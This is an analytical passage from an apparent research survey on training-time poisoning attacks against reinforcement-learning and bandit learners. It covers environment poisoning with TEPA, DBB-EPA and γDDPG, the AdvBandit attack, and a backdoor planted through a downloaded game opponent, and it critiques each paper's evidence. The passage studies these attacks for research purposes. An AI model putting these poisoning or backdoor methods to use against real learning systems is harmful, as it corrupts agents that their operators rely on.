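This is 14.1 for three victims and almost exactly 16 for ten. In a large group, the attacker can be nearly certain that some member is stubborn, so it knows how long the attack will take, but every member gets the treatment the most stubborn one needs. The members also affect each other through the attacker. In the workshop version of *Poisoning the Well*, Bector's group note that when one victim fails to respond, that influences the next change they all face.

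The attacker again starts from each victim's last action in every cell, and condenses each victim's record into a bell curve in a space of few dimensions. It then merges the curves into their Wasserstein barycentre, the single curve with the smallest total squared distance from all of them. In one dimension, the barycentre's centre is the average of the curves' centres, and its width is the average of their widths. Describing the barycentre takes the same number of values for any number of victims, so the attacker can train a strategy on small groups and use it against large ones.

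Merging also hides differences between the victims. Two victims centred at −2 and 2 produce the same merged curve as two victims both centred at 0, if all the curves have a width of 0.5. Bector's group acknowledges that a single barycentre ignores any subgroups.

For comparison, Bector and colleagues extended TEPA to groups by giving the attacker all the individual descriptions side by side. With one victim, this version reached full accuracy within three attack steps. Its accuracy fell with more victims, and with three it did much worse on groups with new seeds than on groups with the seed used in practice. With the merged description, by contrast, strategies trained on two or three victims did better than those trained on one, and new seeds even made the attack slightly faster. They suggest that the fuller description confuses the attacker. The drop on new seeds looks to me like overfitting,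 because a detailed description gives the strategy more peculiarities of its practice victims to rely on.

The experiments covered three kinds of group, with 15-step attacks on freshly initialised victims. The table shows the results for the merged description when the practice and test groups were the same size.

| Kind of group | How the members learn | Largest group | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
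| Implicit collective | Separately, by Q-learning in copies of the environment | 3 | About 1.0 |
| Swarm collective | Through one shared neural network, anonymously | 5 | Above 0.9 |
| True collective | Through one shared neural network that receives a label for each member | 20 | Roughly above 0.8 |

Strategies trained on three separate Q-learners also reached an accuracy of 1.0 on groups of 10 and 20. The average probability of the desired actions was only about 0.5, so many victims probably only weakly preferred those actions. In the other two kinds of group, accuracy fell as the test group grew, but it fell less when the attacker had trained on larger groups.

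These results cover little variety among learners. In the swarm and true collectives, all members share one network, so the attacker faces a single learner that controls several agents. Only the implicit collective consists of separate learners, and they differ in their random seeds but not in their algorithm. Bector et al. leave mixed groups to future work. A group's average accuracy also doesn't show how the failures are spread. An average of 0.8 in a group of 20 could mean that the attack fails on every member in a fifth of the targeted states, or that it fails completely on four members.

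### Proxies that do their worst

An attacker can also choose the most difficult proxies possible. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor attack by a downloaded opponent that the victim trains against in a game. Part of the attack is a policy that rewards the victim by losing to it quickly. This policy has to work on any victim, so the attack trains it against ten randomly initialised proxies that are also learning to lose. If it can lose even to them, it should be able to lose to a victim that is trying to win.

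The finished attack was then tested on victims that each used one of two algorithms and one of two kinds of network. A convolutional network (CNN) received the last ten frames of the game, while an LSTM could also retain information from earlier ones. The table shows how often the trigger produced the planted behaviour after training.

| Game | PPO, CNN | DQN, CNN | PPO, LSTM | DQN, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
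| Pong | 34% | 31% | 48% | 39% |
| Boxing | 35% | 34% | 91% | 87% |
| Surround | 67% | 53% | 83% | 84% |

Changing the network shifted the success rate by up to 56 percentage points, while changing the algorithm shifted it by at most 14. Liu and colleagues attribute the network's effect to the LSTM's better handling of delayed rewards. A list of algorithms would therefore leave out the network, which was the feature that mattered most.

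The table can't show how much the attacker lost by practising on proxies, because no attacker practised on a copy of the real victim for comparison. The PPO and DQN columns may not test transfer between algorithms either. Liu and colleagues trained another part of the attacker with "the corresponding RL training algorithm, DQN or PPO", which suggests that the proxies may have used the same algorithm as the victim.

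### What the proxies need to cover

Choosing the strategy that did best in practice makes overfitting more likely. Bector and colleagues save a strategy whenever it equals or beats the earlier ones on any of eight measures. They score each strategy on a single freshly initialised group of stand-in victims, so a strategy can score well just because that group was easy to attack.

More proxies reduce this kind of luck, but they help with a new victim only if they vary in the right respects. In the earlier examples, the learner has two actions, and its preferred one starts to give a reward of −1. Proxies with a learning rate of 0.1 and starting values between 0.5 and 2 switch actions after 4 to 11 updates. A victim with a starting value of 1 but a learning rate of 0.02 switches after 35. Adding more proxies from the original range would not prepare the attacker for this victim, because they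 would all have a learning rate of 0.1.

The published experiments vary their learners only in limited ways. The learners in TEPA all have a learning rate of 0.1, whatever their algorithm. The millions of victims in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* share one set of settings per task, and the test groups in *Poisoning the Well* differ from the practice groups in size, seeds or starting weights. A better set of proxies would include fast and slow learners, different amounts of exploration, and networks with and without memory. Including two algorithms that respond to changes in nearly the same way, as Q-learning and Sarsa often do, adds little variety.

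If the proxies vary widely and the attacker can't tell them apart, it has to settle on a compromise that suits none of them especially well. TEPA's network receives the victim's current policy and the current terrain, but not the policy from before the last change, so it can't directly measure how much the policy has just changed. Adding slow learners to its training would probably help more if the network also had a record of earlier steps.

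To measure the effect of a mismatch between the stand-ins and the real victim, an experimenter could introduce one kind of difference at a time. For example, they could train one attack strategy on victims with learning rates from 0.05 to 0.2 and a second on exact copies of a victim with a rate of 0.02, then test both on that victim. The gap between their success rates would show how much not knowing the learning rate weakens the attack.

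## Inferring the victim from its behaviour

TEPA's network takes the victim's current policy as an input, but an attacker facing a black-box victim can't read that policy and has to estimate it from the victim's actions. The victim keeps learning while the attacker collects these actions, so they come from many slightly different policies.

### Summarising the victim and its environment

In 2022, Xu and colleagues extended TEPA to an attacker that knows neither the victim nor the environment, and called the result the double-black-box environment-poisoning attack (DBB-EPA). The attacker can adjust a physical quantity, such as the height of the terrain or the strength of the wind, but does not know how that quantity affects the victim's moves. It sees the victim's states and actions but not the rewards.

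The attacker trains three neural networks:

- The encoder E turns a trajectory τ, which is a sequence of states and actions, into a short list of numbers z.
- The policy decoder predicts the victim's action from z and the victim's state.
- The dynamics decoder predicts the next state from z, the current state and the action.

For training, the attacker takes two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ from the same attack step. It encodes τ₁ and uses the result to predict τ₂:

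maximise Σ [ log p(a′ | s′, E(τ₁)) + log p(s′ | s, a, E(τ₁)) ]

The sum runs over the moves in τ₂, so memorising details specific to τ₁ would not help. The summary has to capture what the two trajectories share, which is the victim's policy and the way its environment responds. These are the two factors in Pᵢ = Tᵢπᵢ, the process that TEPA's cost compares with the attacker's ideal.

DBB-EPA can't calculate TEPA's cost, because it knows neither factor. It compares summaries instead. The attacker encodes a trajectory of the target policy in the untouched environment, calls the result z\*, and uses this cost:

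c = (1 − ω) (1 − z · z\* / ‖z‖‖z\*‖) + ω ‖e − e₀‖ / ‖e_limit − e₀‖

The fraction z · z\* / ‖z‖‖z\*‖ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two summaries point in the same direction. The current environment setting is e, the original is e₀, and e_limit is the furthest setting the attacker may use. The second term is needed because a trajectory covers only places the victim visits, so the first term doesn't penalise changes elsewhere. With ω at 0.1, a similarity of 0.8 and terrain 40% of the way to the limit, the cost is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22.

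The attack then proceeds much like TEPA, except that the attacker's network receives z instead of the victim's policy.

The attacker still practises on a proxy, so it needs an environment it can run, but it does not need a description of that environment. It also needs examples of the target behaviour, and may have to train its own agent to produce them.

### How well DBB-EPA worked

In the 3D grid world, DBB-EPA's accuracy against a Q-learning victim was comparable to TEPA's, although TEPA was given knowledge of the environment. Practice took 83,066 seconds (about 23 hours) for DBB-EPA, 19% longer than the 69,537 seconds for TEPA. Carrying out the finished attack took about 30 seconds with either method.

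Xu and colleagues also tested an attack strategy trained on a Q-learning proxy against other learners. Q-learning and Sarsa victims adopted the target policy within 500 episodes, while a Monte Carlo victim had reached 80% accuracy by then. They attribute the delay to the fact that Monte Carlo learning updates only after an episode ends. Noise in long episodes is a more likely cause, because Monte Carlo learning quickly learned the new penalty in the earlier five-move example.

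With more weight on effort, the attack changed the terrain less but took longer to learn. Raising this weight, ω, from 0 to 0.5 reduced the final distance from the original terrain from 21.6 to 16.1. Two-thirds of that reduction came from raising it to 0.1. Practice converged within 300 episodes at ω = 0.1 but took 800 at 0.5.

The second test environment was LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The attacker controlled the wind and wanted the craft to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 time steps. The victims were deep learners that used a deep Q-network (DQN), PPO, or vanilla policy gradient (VPG), an older method that updates its policy once per episode. The attacker changed the wind every 80 episodes.

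| Victim | Attack steps needed, DQN proxy | Attack steps needed, PPO proxy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2 | 2 |
| PPO | 3 | 3 |
| VPG | 10 | 10 |

The number of steps depended on the victim, not the proxy, so practising on the wrong one of these two algorithms did not measurably slow the attack. Attacks on VPG took longest, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its infrequent updates. They did not train a strategy on a VPG proxy, so a better-matched strategy might have been faster.

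The LunarLander results are weaker evidence than the grid results, where accuracy measured the victim's actual choices. In LunarLander, an attack counted as successful when the cosine similarity between the victim's summary and the target's exceeded 90%, and the attacker had been trained to increase that same similarity. A similarity of 90% allows an angle of about 26 degrees between the summaries, and nothing in the encoder's training relates that angle to a number of wrong actions. Xu and colleagues also plotted 500 trajectories from each poisoned victim and found that they overlapped with the target's, but the plots show summaries from the same encoder. Counting how many landers hovered for 1,000 steps would have been a more independent test.

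### Keeping only the last action

Bector and colleagues estimate the victim more simply. Their attacker keeps only the victim's last action from each cell, because they assume that the victim's policy changes after every move and consider it impractical to give the attacker every trajectory from a period of training. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, summarises this record in five numbers. Its decoder takes those numbers and a cell, and returns a probability for each action.

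Bector and colleagues train the autoencoder in advance, so its numbers mean the same thing throughout the attacker's practice. DBB-EPA's encoder keeps learning during practice, so the attacker's stored experience includes summaries and costs from earlier versions of the encoder.

The record can combine an action from the first of 80 episodes with one from the last. This does less harm with a Q-learner than with a neural network, because a row of the Q-learner's table changes only when it acts in that cell. The row behind each recorded action has therefore changed only once since, though that one change can make the record wrong. Victim A, for example, took action 2, received its first poisoned reward and switched to preferring action 1, but the record would still show action 2. In a neural network, learning in one cell also changes preferences in others, so old entries can be badly out of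 date and the record may describe a policy that the victim never had.

The record also doesn't show how strong each preference is. Bector and colleagues attack softmax victims, which sometimes take an action they don't prefer. If a victim with two actions chooses its favourite 70% of the time, the last action is misleading in 30% of cells. Taking the most common of the last five actions reduces this to 16%, if the policy hasn't changed. A longer record would reduce the noise further but include more actions from the victim's earlier policies.

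The method works only with a limited number of distinct states. In a continuous environment such as LunarLander, the victim rarely returns to exactly the same state, so an attacker would need something like DBB-EPA's encoder.

### What actions reveal about a learner

If the victim is a no-regret learner, its last action is a useful guide to what it is rewarded for. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards. Rewards are scaled so that any two differ by at most 1. In an environment with one state, they prove that an observer who always copies the learner's previous action loses at most 1 more than the learner's regret. They give a similar result for several states, with the number of states in place of 1.

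They also prove that a no-regret learner need not reveal anything more. For any method of estimating the rewards, there is some no-regret learner for which the observer's total error grows in proportion to time. For example, a learner that goes straight to the best action and stays there behaves the same whether the alternative is nearly as good or worthless. An attacker would want to know how good the alternative is, because that affects how much poison the attack needs.

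A softmax learner gives more away, because it takes bad actions less often than mediocre ones. If it takes two actions with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the difference between their values is

Q₁ − Q₂ = (1/β) ln(p₁ / p₂)

where β sets how strongly the learner favours higher values. With β at 1, a split of 98% to 2% means a difference of about 3.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate the values well by counting actions in this way. The learner's own estimates must converge, and the observer must know β and the sum of the values. A last-action record throws these counts away.

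### Inferring what a bandit learner values

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from actions to the rewards that would explain them. Telikani and Gandomi use it in AdvBandit, their 2026 attack on contextual bandits. In their restaurant and film experiments, the victim chooses among ten options in each of 5,000 rounds, using 20 numbers that describe each option. One option gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The attacker sees the descriptions and the choices but not the rewards. In 200 rounds, it changes each number in the descriptions by at most 0.3 to make the victim choose badly.

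Many bandit learners add a bonus to options they are unsure about, so that they try them. The attacker's model of the victim has the same form:

Q(x, a) = h(x, a) + β σ(x, a)

Here x is the description, h is the estimated reward, σ is the victim's estimated uncertainty, and β sets the size of the bonus. The model turns the scores into choice probabilities with a softmax rule. Every 100 rounds, the attacker refits the model to make the victim's choices over the last 400 rounds as probable as possible.

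Only the sum of h and βσ affects the fit. The attacker could raise h for an option and lower σ to match, and the model would predict the same choices. A good fit therefore shows that the model predicts the victim's choices, but not that it has separated the victim's reward estimate from its uncertainty.

Telikani and Gandomi bound the average distance between the victim's true choice probabilities π and the model's version π̂:

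E[TV(π, π̂)] ≤ O(√(d/W)) + c · g(Δ, t)

TV is the total variation distance, d is the number of parameters in the model, and W is the number of rounds in the window. The first term is the error from limited data, and the second is the victim's drift since the last refit. Δ is the interval between refits, t is the round, and c and g depend on the victim's algorithm. For R-NeuralUCB, a learner designed to resist corrupted data, g is √(Δ/t), so the model can fall behind the victim most easily early in training.

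The bound assumes the model can represent the victim's policy exactly. A looser version adds a fixed error, which Telikani and Gandomi put at about 0.02 in practice. The bound also assumes the choices in a window are independent samples from one policy, although the victim is still learning as it makes them. The window's length must grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

The experiments are far from these conditions. The model has 10,433 parameters and the window has 400 rounds, so √(d/W) is about 5, while a total variation distance can never exceed 1. Unless the constant hidden in the O is small, the bound gives no guarantee. The proof also appears to support only the fourth root of d/W, in which case halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of four. Ignoring constants, the theory requires a refit about every 71 rounds for most of the victims and every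 8 for one of them. Telikani and Gandomi state that their interval of 100 satisfies all the limits, but it exceeds both figures.

The model seems to help. Against R-NeuralUCB on restaurant data from Yelp, the full attack caused a regret of 673, while random alterations caused 134. An attacker given the true rewards did no better, causing 628, though the difference is within the reported spread. The true rewards may not be the best information for an attacker, because a victim that is still learning acts on its own estimates, even when they are wrong.

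Replacing the model with one that simply imitates the victim's choices reduced the regret to 412. This is surprising, because both models are fitted to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The gap presumably comes from other differences between them.

The choice of window shows the cost of estimating a moving target. The table gives the victim's regret for several settings.

| Window (rounds) | Refit every | Regret, Yelp | Regret, MovieLens |
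|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 453 | 425 |
| 100 | 50 | 513 | 529 |
| 400 | 50 | 742 | 699 |
| 400 | 100 | 684 | 718 |
| 400 | 200 | 615 | 618 |
| 800 | 200 | 505 | 494 |

When the attacker refit its model of the victim every 50 rounds, a longer window of past choices helped because it gave the model more data. When the attacker refit every 200 rounds, lengthening the window from 400 to 800 rounds made the attack worse, probably because the window then included too many choices from an earlier stage of the victim's learning.

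The absolute figures deserve caution. For the same victim, data and number of attacks, Telikani and Gandomi report a regret of 673, 573 or 393 in different places. They also report that attacking in every round succeeded 51% of the time, which should produce a regret well over 2,000, but they give 721.

A bandit is also easier to infer from its behaviour than a reinforcement learner in a grid, because it has no later states to plan for. Its choices reflect immediate rewards plus a bonus for exploration. In a grid, an action may reflect a reward ten moves away, and the observer would need to know the dynamics to infer that reward. AdvBandit also has to predict only how the victim will choose in the current round, while an attacker that changes the terrain has to predict what the victim will have learned by the end of the attack step.

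### An estimate without error bars

An encoder returns a summary of the same size however much the attacker has seen. Suppose a victim takes the target action on three of four visits to a cell. The natural estimate of that action's probability is 75%, the same as after 300 of 400 visits. A belief distinguishes the two cases. If the attacker initially considers every probability equally likely, after four visits it can be 90% sure only that the true value lies between 34% and 92%. After 400 visits, the range is 71% to 78%.

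A network can learn to be cautious when it has seen little, and DBB-EPA's training encourages this by penalising confident predictions that turn out wrong. But the attacker also needs to know why a prediction is uncertain, and the prediction doesn't include that. If the policy decoder gives an action a probability of 50%, the victim may be choosing at random, or it may be one of two predictable victims that the attacker can't yet tell apart. Waiting for one more observation before making a large change would be worthwhile in the second case, because it would reveal which victim the attacker faces, but it would achieve nothing in the first.

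Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) come closer to a belief about a learner in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, though for a benign purpose. They use records of patients, organs and decisions to infer how doctors' views on allocating donated livers have changed over the years. Their method samples sequences of views that could have led to those decisions, and the spread of the samples shows how uncertain the reconstruction is. However, it gives only single estimates of the learner's starting views and the true rewards.

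The method assumes that the doctors update their views by Bayes' rule and choose by a softmax rule. A second version assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly. Hüyük and colleagues chose bandits partly because they are easier to analyse, and left environments where actions affect later states to future work.

### The same behaviour can lead to different learning

If victims A and B chose by a softmax rule, a patient attacker could tell them apart before the attack. Some other pairs would be indistinguishable at that stage, however long the attacker watched. B, with a Q-table of (0, 4), would look the same as a new victim with a table of (10, 14), which perhaps started with high values to encourage exploration. A softmax rule depends only on the difference between the entries, so with β at 1, both victims take action 2 about 98% of the time.

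The attacker now sets the reward for action 2 to −1. If the victim keeps taking this action and has a learning rate of 0.1, the entries for action 2 change as follows.

| Poisoned updates | Table starting at (0, 4) | Chance of action 2 | Table starting at (10, 14) | Chance of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 98% | 14.00 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.50 | 97% | 12.50 | 92% |
| 2 | 3.05 | 95% | 11.15 | 76% |
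| 3 | 2.65 | 93% | 9.94 | 48% |

The new victim changes its preference after three updates, while B needs 16. The poisoned reward is further below the new victim's expectations than B's, so each update moves the new victim's entry further.

Two deep Q-networks that behave alike can also differ in how much experience from before the attack they have stored.

DBB-EPA's training does little to make the encoder capture such differences. Its decoders predict the victim's current behaviour rather than its behaviour after the next change. The attacker also pairs trajectories from an attack step without regard to their order, so any learning between them acts as noise. If the attacker instead encoded a trajectory from one attack step and predicted one from the next, with the intervening change as an extra input, the summary would have to include information about how the victim learns.

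Research on inferring a learner's rewards already uses changes in behaviour in this way, but it depends on strong assumptions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the learner's policy parameters after every update and looks for rewards that explain the changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires only states and actions, but assumes that the learner follows a particular rule:

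θ′ = θ + α ∇J

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and ∇J is the direction that most increases expected return. The observer must also know the learning rate α. Otherwise, it could not distinguish a learner with rate α and rewards 2R from one with rate 2α and rewards R, because both make the same updates. The two would respond differently to reward poisoning, since the same addition to the reward would shift the second learner's update twice as far.

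## Changing the planning horizon when the victim is uncertain

An attacker that doesn't know the victim's learning rate may still predict the result of the next attack step fairly well. Its predictions for later steps are worse because each builds on earlier errors. The attacker can compensate by lowering its own discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Bector and colleagues let this discount factor change during the attack, and argue that this reduces the effect of the attacker's uncertainty about the victim.

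### Why looking less far ahead can help

A planner with a perfect model gains only a faster calculation by ignoring later rewards. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that ignoring them can also improve the plan when the planner has to estimate its model from data. They distinguish two discount factors. The task sets γ_eval, which determines how good a plan really is. The planner uses γ to choose a plan, and may set it lower than γ_eval.

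A planner that uses an estimated model can overfit, choosing a plan that looks best only because of an error in the model. Suppose a safe plan is worth 1 and ten longer plans are worth 0.8 each, but the planner's estimate of each longer plan is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, with equal probability. If the planner considers only one longer plan, it wrongly prefers that plan half the time. If it considers all ten, at least one looks better than the safe plan 99.9% of the time.

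Lowering γ reduces the number of policies that could be optimal. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, barring ties. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies could then be optimal.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the planner loses at most

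(γ_eval − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of observations of each state-action pair, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at this γ. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. With γ_eval at 0.99 and R_max at 1, raising γ from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the first term from 90 to 0 but multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100, from 200 to 20,000.

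The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. In this example, no policy can lose more than 100, but with 10 states and 2 actions, the bound at γ = 0.90 falls below 100 only after every state-action pair has been observed more than 2,700 times.

Experiments still support the general pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of that size and estimated models from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The best γ rose as the planner got more data, but it averaged no more than about 0.65, even though γ_eval was 0.99. According to *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon also gets longer when the planner relies more on accurate prior knowledge of the transitions. An attacker should therefore plan further ahead when it knows its victim well.

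Most attackers in this literature train a neural network to estimate the value of each change to the environment, rather than building an explicit model of the victim. Errors in those estimates can cause similar trouble. Petrik and Scherrer's *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* gives an example from Tetris, where a line removed late counts as much as one removed early, so the natural discount factor is 1. A program using that factor to estimate values removed about 4,000 lines per game. With a factor between 0.84 and 0.88, it removed just over 20,000.

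Petrik and Scherrer warn that the standard error bounds are too loose to explain this improvement fully. They favor the explanation that Tetris gives rewards only occasionally, while estimation errors arise at every move, so a lower discount factor removes more error than reward. This explanation doesn't apply well to an attacker that receives a reward at every attack step.

How much a short horizon costs depends on how strongly the planner's actions affect what happens next. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, measure this by the largest difference that a choice of action can make to the probabilities of the next state:

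δ_M = max over s, a, a′ of Σₛ′ | P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a′) |

If actions don't affect the next state, δ_M is 0 and ignoring the future doesn't make the plan worse. The maximum value of δ_M is 2. They conclude that a shorter horizon may help, especially when the planner can't see the whole state.

An attacker on the 3D grid doesn't fit that description, even though it can't see the victim's Q-table, because it sees the terrain, and two different changes to the heights always lead to two different terrains. Its δ_M is therefore 2, the value at which their bound allows the largest loss from a short horizon. For a short horizon to help, it would have to reduce estimation error enough to outweigh that loss.

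### Horizons in a 15-step attack

A common rule of thumb is that the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. The table compares four discount factors for a 15-step attack. One is 0.95, which Bector and colleagues used for TEPA, where the attacker practises on one proxy.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of the last step's reward | Share of total weight on the first five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
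| 0.80 | 5 steps | 4% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 23% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 49% | 42% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 87% | 35% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon extends far beyond the end of the attack, so the attacker gives all 15 steps almost equal weight. With a factor of 0.80, it mostly plans for the next few steps. This can be a handicap because a cell's height can change by at most 1 at a time, so a barrier can take several steps to build. If a barrier starts to affect the victim only after four more changes, the attacker counts the resulting gain at 41% of its value with a factor of 0.80 and 96% with 0.99.

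A lower discount factor would be justified if an unexpected response from the victim could ruin the attacker's plan. Suppose the victim has a 90% chance of responding as expected at each step, and one unexpected response makes the rest of the plan worthless. The attacker then gets a reward n steps away only if all n responses are as expected, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it should multiply that reward by (0.9 × 0.99)ⁿ, as if the factor were about 0.89. If the attacker can watch the victim and correct its plan, an unexpected response does less harm, and the right factor is closer to 0.99.

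### How γDDPG works

Bector and colleagues propose an algorithm called γDDPG. It modifies DDPG, a standard method that trains two neural networks together. The actor network chooses an action, and the critic network estimates how much reward will follow.

TEPA measures accuracy and effort with a single cost. In γDDPG the reward covers only accuracy, and effort affects the attacker only through the discount factor. Each attack step in training goes as follows:

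1. The actor chooses the height changes, the attacker adds random noise to them in order to explore, and the victim trains on the new terrain.
2. The attacker receives a reward that depends on how close the victim's behaviour is to the target.
3. The attacker calculates a discount factor for the new situation and stores it with the rest of the step.
4. It draws a random batch of stored steps and uses them to improve both networks.

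In the last of these, the critic's old estimate moves towards the value

y = r + γ(x′) Q′(x′, σ′(x′))

Here r is the reward, and x′ is the new situation, meaning the terrain and the victim's behaviour after the change. σ′(x′) is the next change the actor would make, and Q′ is the critic's estimate of the reward that would follow. The primes on σ and Q mark slowly updated copies of the actor and critic networks, which make training more stable. Ordinary DDPG uses the same formula with a constant γ.

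Because every situation has its own discount factor, the factors multiply along the way:

G = r₁ + γ(x₁) r₂ + γ(x₁) γ(x₂) r₃ + …

If the first three situations have factors of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85, the fourth reward counts for 80% of its value.

The discount factor is low in good situations, where the victim follows much of the target policy on nearly original terrain, and high in bad ones, where the attacker has changed the terrain a lot and achieved little. Bector and colleagues reason that an attacker in a good situation should look for improvements nearby, because it has less reason to trust its estimates of distant rewards. An attacker in a bad situation should consider more distant rewards because it needs to leave that situation. The factor changes gradually because the limit on each height change keeps successive terrains similar.

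They compare this to a trust region, a limit on how far a learning algorithm may change its policy in one update. The comparison is loose because a low discount factor only makes the attacker care less about what happens later. It doesn't rule out any terrain or affect how much the attacker can change at one step.

### Four ways to set the discount factor

The attacker scores a situation by its distance from the target policy on the original terrain, which is the same ideal that TEPA's cost uses. Bector and colleagues try two things to compare with this ideal and two measures of distance, which gives four discount functions.

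| Name | Compared with the ideal | Measure of distance | Responds to | Range of γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLR | Victim's present behaviour on the present terrain | Kullback-Leibler rate | Effort and accuracy | 0.90–0.99 |
| WD | Victim's present behaviour on the present terrain | Wasserstein | Effort and accuracy | 0.80–0.99 |
| TargetKLR | Target behaviour on the present terrain | Kullback-Leibler rate | Effort only | 0.90–0.99 |
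| TargetWD | Target behaviour on the present terrain | Wasserstein | Effort only | 0.80–0.99 |

The two "Target" versions don't measure accuracy because they assume the target behaviour on both sides of the comparison, so only the terrain can differ. Both distances can in principle be any number from zero upwards, and the attacker rescales them to the range in the last column.

The Kullback-Leibler rate compares the probabilities of the victim's moves, but takes no account of how far apart the cells are. The Wasserstein distance does. It treats probability as something to be carried from place to place, and finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other:

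W(p, p\*) = min over β of Σ β(x, y) d(x, y)

The transport plan β(x, y) is the amount of probability to carry from x to y, and d(x, y) is the distance between x and y. In γDDPG, p and p\* describe where the victim would be and what it would do after a fixed number of moves.

For example, if 10% of the probability has to move by one cell, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, and if it has to move by five cells, 0.5. The Kullback-Leibler measure would be the same in both cases if the ideal gave both wrong cells the same probability. Bector and colleagues also expect the Wasserstein distance to be less sensitive to small errors in the attacker's noisy record of the victim's behaviour.

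### What the experiments found

The experiments use the 4 × 4 grid and the softmax Q-learning victim from the first section. The target path is three times as long as the shortest one, and the terrain also discourages it. Suppose the shortest path takes three moves, the target takes nine, and every move succeeds. With the victim's discount factor of 0.9, the two routes are worth −2.7 and −6.1. The attacker has to make every shorter route worse than −6.1 without making the target path worse. TEPA's original grid experiments used targets as short as the best path.

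Bector and colleagues first gave the attacker a constant discount factor. During training, low factors led to high accuracy but required slightly more effort, while higher factors made accuracy more variable. In later tests on new victims, accuracy was highest at a factor of 0.90 rather than at the lowest factors. They then used 0.90 as the baseline for comparison with four discount factors that changed over time.

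That constant factor also looked better than all four changing factors during training, on both attack accuracy and the average probability of the target actions. The best strategy from each method then attacked 20 test victims, half of which started from different random values than the victim in training. In all 20 attacks, however, WD had a higher mean accuracy and a lower mean effort than every other method.

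The other changing factors did less well. TargetKLR ended with an accuracy of about 0.65, similar to the constant factor. TargetWD reached only about 0.5, leaving the victim unconverted in about half of the targeted states. Its effort fell to zero by the end, which means the attacker had stopped altering the terrain, though not necessarily restored it.

In an earlier workshop version, *Should Importance of an Attack’s Future be Determined by its Current Success?*, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) picked TargetWD as the best of the four because it needed the least effort. That version did not include the test on victims with other initial values. Its algorithm, as written, also gives the victim a new Q-table after every change to the terrain, whereas the 2024 algorithm lets the victim keep its table. If the code matched the written algorithms, the two versions studied quite different victims.

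After about 11,000 practice attacks on this task, TEPA's accuracy hardly changed, and it was still not improving after about 20,000. In the tests, it was less accurate and slower than both WD and TargetKLR. In the workshop version, its strategies took 180 times as long to carry out.

This comparison shows that γDDPG as a whole suits the longer target path better than TEPA, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor. TEPA also used a different reward, trained its encoder during the attack instead of beforehand, and was trained only once because it was so slow. The attacker with a constant discount factor of 0.95 would be a better comparison, because it shares TEPA's discount factor but has γDDPG's reward and encoder. If it also clearly beat TEPA, much of TEPA's disadvantage would have to come from something other than the changing horizon.

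### Does the method reduce uncertainty?

Bector and colleagues state in their abstract that γDDPG "reduces the effect of uncertainty the attacker has about the victim". Bector repeats the claim in a doctoral thesis, *Manipulating adaptive processes by constructive training-time attacks* (2024). The detailed description in the paper's appendix presents it only as a hypothesis. The experiments measure accuracy, effort and time, but not the attacker's uncertainty or prediction error.

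The discount factor does not measure uncertainty. Victims A and B from the earlier examples behave alike but need 1 and 16 poisoned updates to switch. On the same terrain, they produce the same discount factor whether or not the attacker knows which one it faces. Even an attacker that understands its victim perfectly uses a long horizon in a bad situation.

The rule may even be backwards. Every practice attack starts on the original terrain, so the attacker probably has the most experience there. The theory of Jiang and colleagues would then favour a longer horizon there than on heavily altered terrain, which the attacker has seen less often. TargetKLR and TargetWD instead use a shorter horizon on the original terrain.

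The rule is easier to justify if the attacker's estimates are about equally unreliable everywhere. The attacker can then ignore doubtful estimates of later reward when it already has most of what it wants, and act on them when it is in a bad situation and has less to lose. This is a reason to take more risk in bad situations, but it doesn't reduce the attacker's uncertainty.

The results with constant factors don't fit the overfitting explanation well either. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, lowering the discount factor made plans look worse in the estimated model but, up to a point, made them better in the real environment. In the attack experiments, low factors did well in training but didn't carry over to new victims. They may just have made the attacker's learning problem easier. WD shows the expected pattern, since it did worse than the constant factor in training and better in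 the tests. It's unclear whether it did so by shortening the attacker's planning horizon, because Bector and colleagues don't report which discount factors the attacker used.

The attacker also knew more than the term "black-box" suggests. It knew the environment exactly and needed that knowledge to calculate the discount factor, since all four functions compare the present dynamics with the original ones. An attacker that didn't know the environment would need a substitute to use these functions, such as the learned summaries in DBB-EPA. During practice, the victim also started from the same random values each time, so the attacker didn't have to learn to handle uncertainty about initialisation.

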